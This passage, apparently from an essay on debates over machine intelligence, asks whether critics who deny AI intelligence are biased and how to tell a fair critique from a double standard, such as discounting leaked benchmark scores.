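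Even a denial that turns out to be wrong needn't be biased, as Piet Hut's forecast about Go and Claude's about the Riemann hypothesis show. Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that the topic is emotional because it "challenges human exceptionalism". That is probably true of many people, but the experiments with "AI" labels can't show whether Maudlin or Quattrociocchi is biased. The first commenter on the Daily Nous report similarly objected that if the commentary's argument were compelling, it wouldn't need to cast doubt on the people who reject it.

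Bias is easier to prove when a critic applies a specific double standard. A critic who calls a model unintelligent because it sometimes misremembers, but forgives the same lapse in a colleague, is holding the model to a standard that humans don't meet. So is one who demands that a machine master every field. But it is fair to discount a benchmark score because the answers may have leaked, as any examiner would, provided the critic stops discounting scores when the questions are new.
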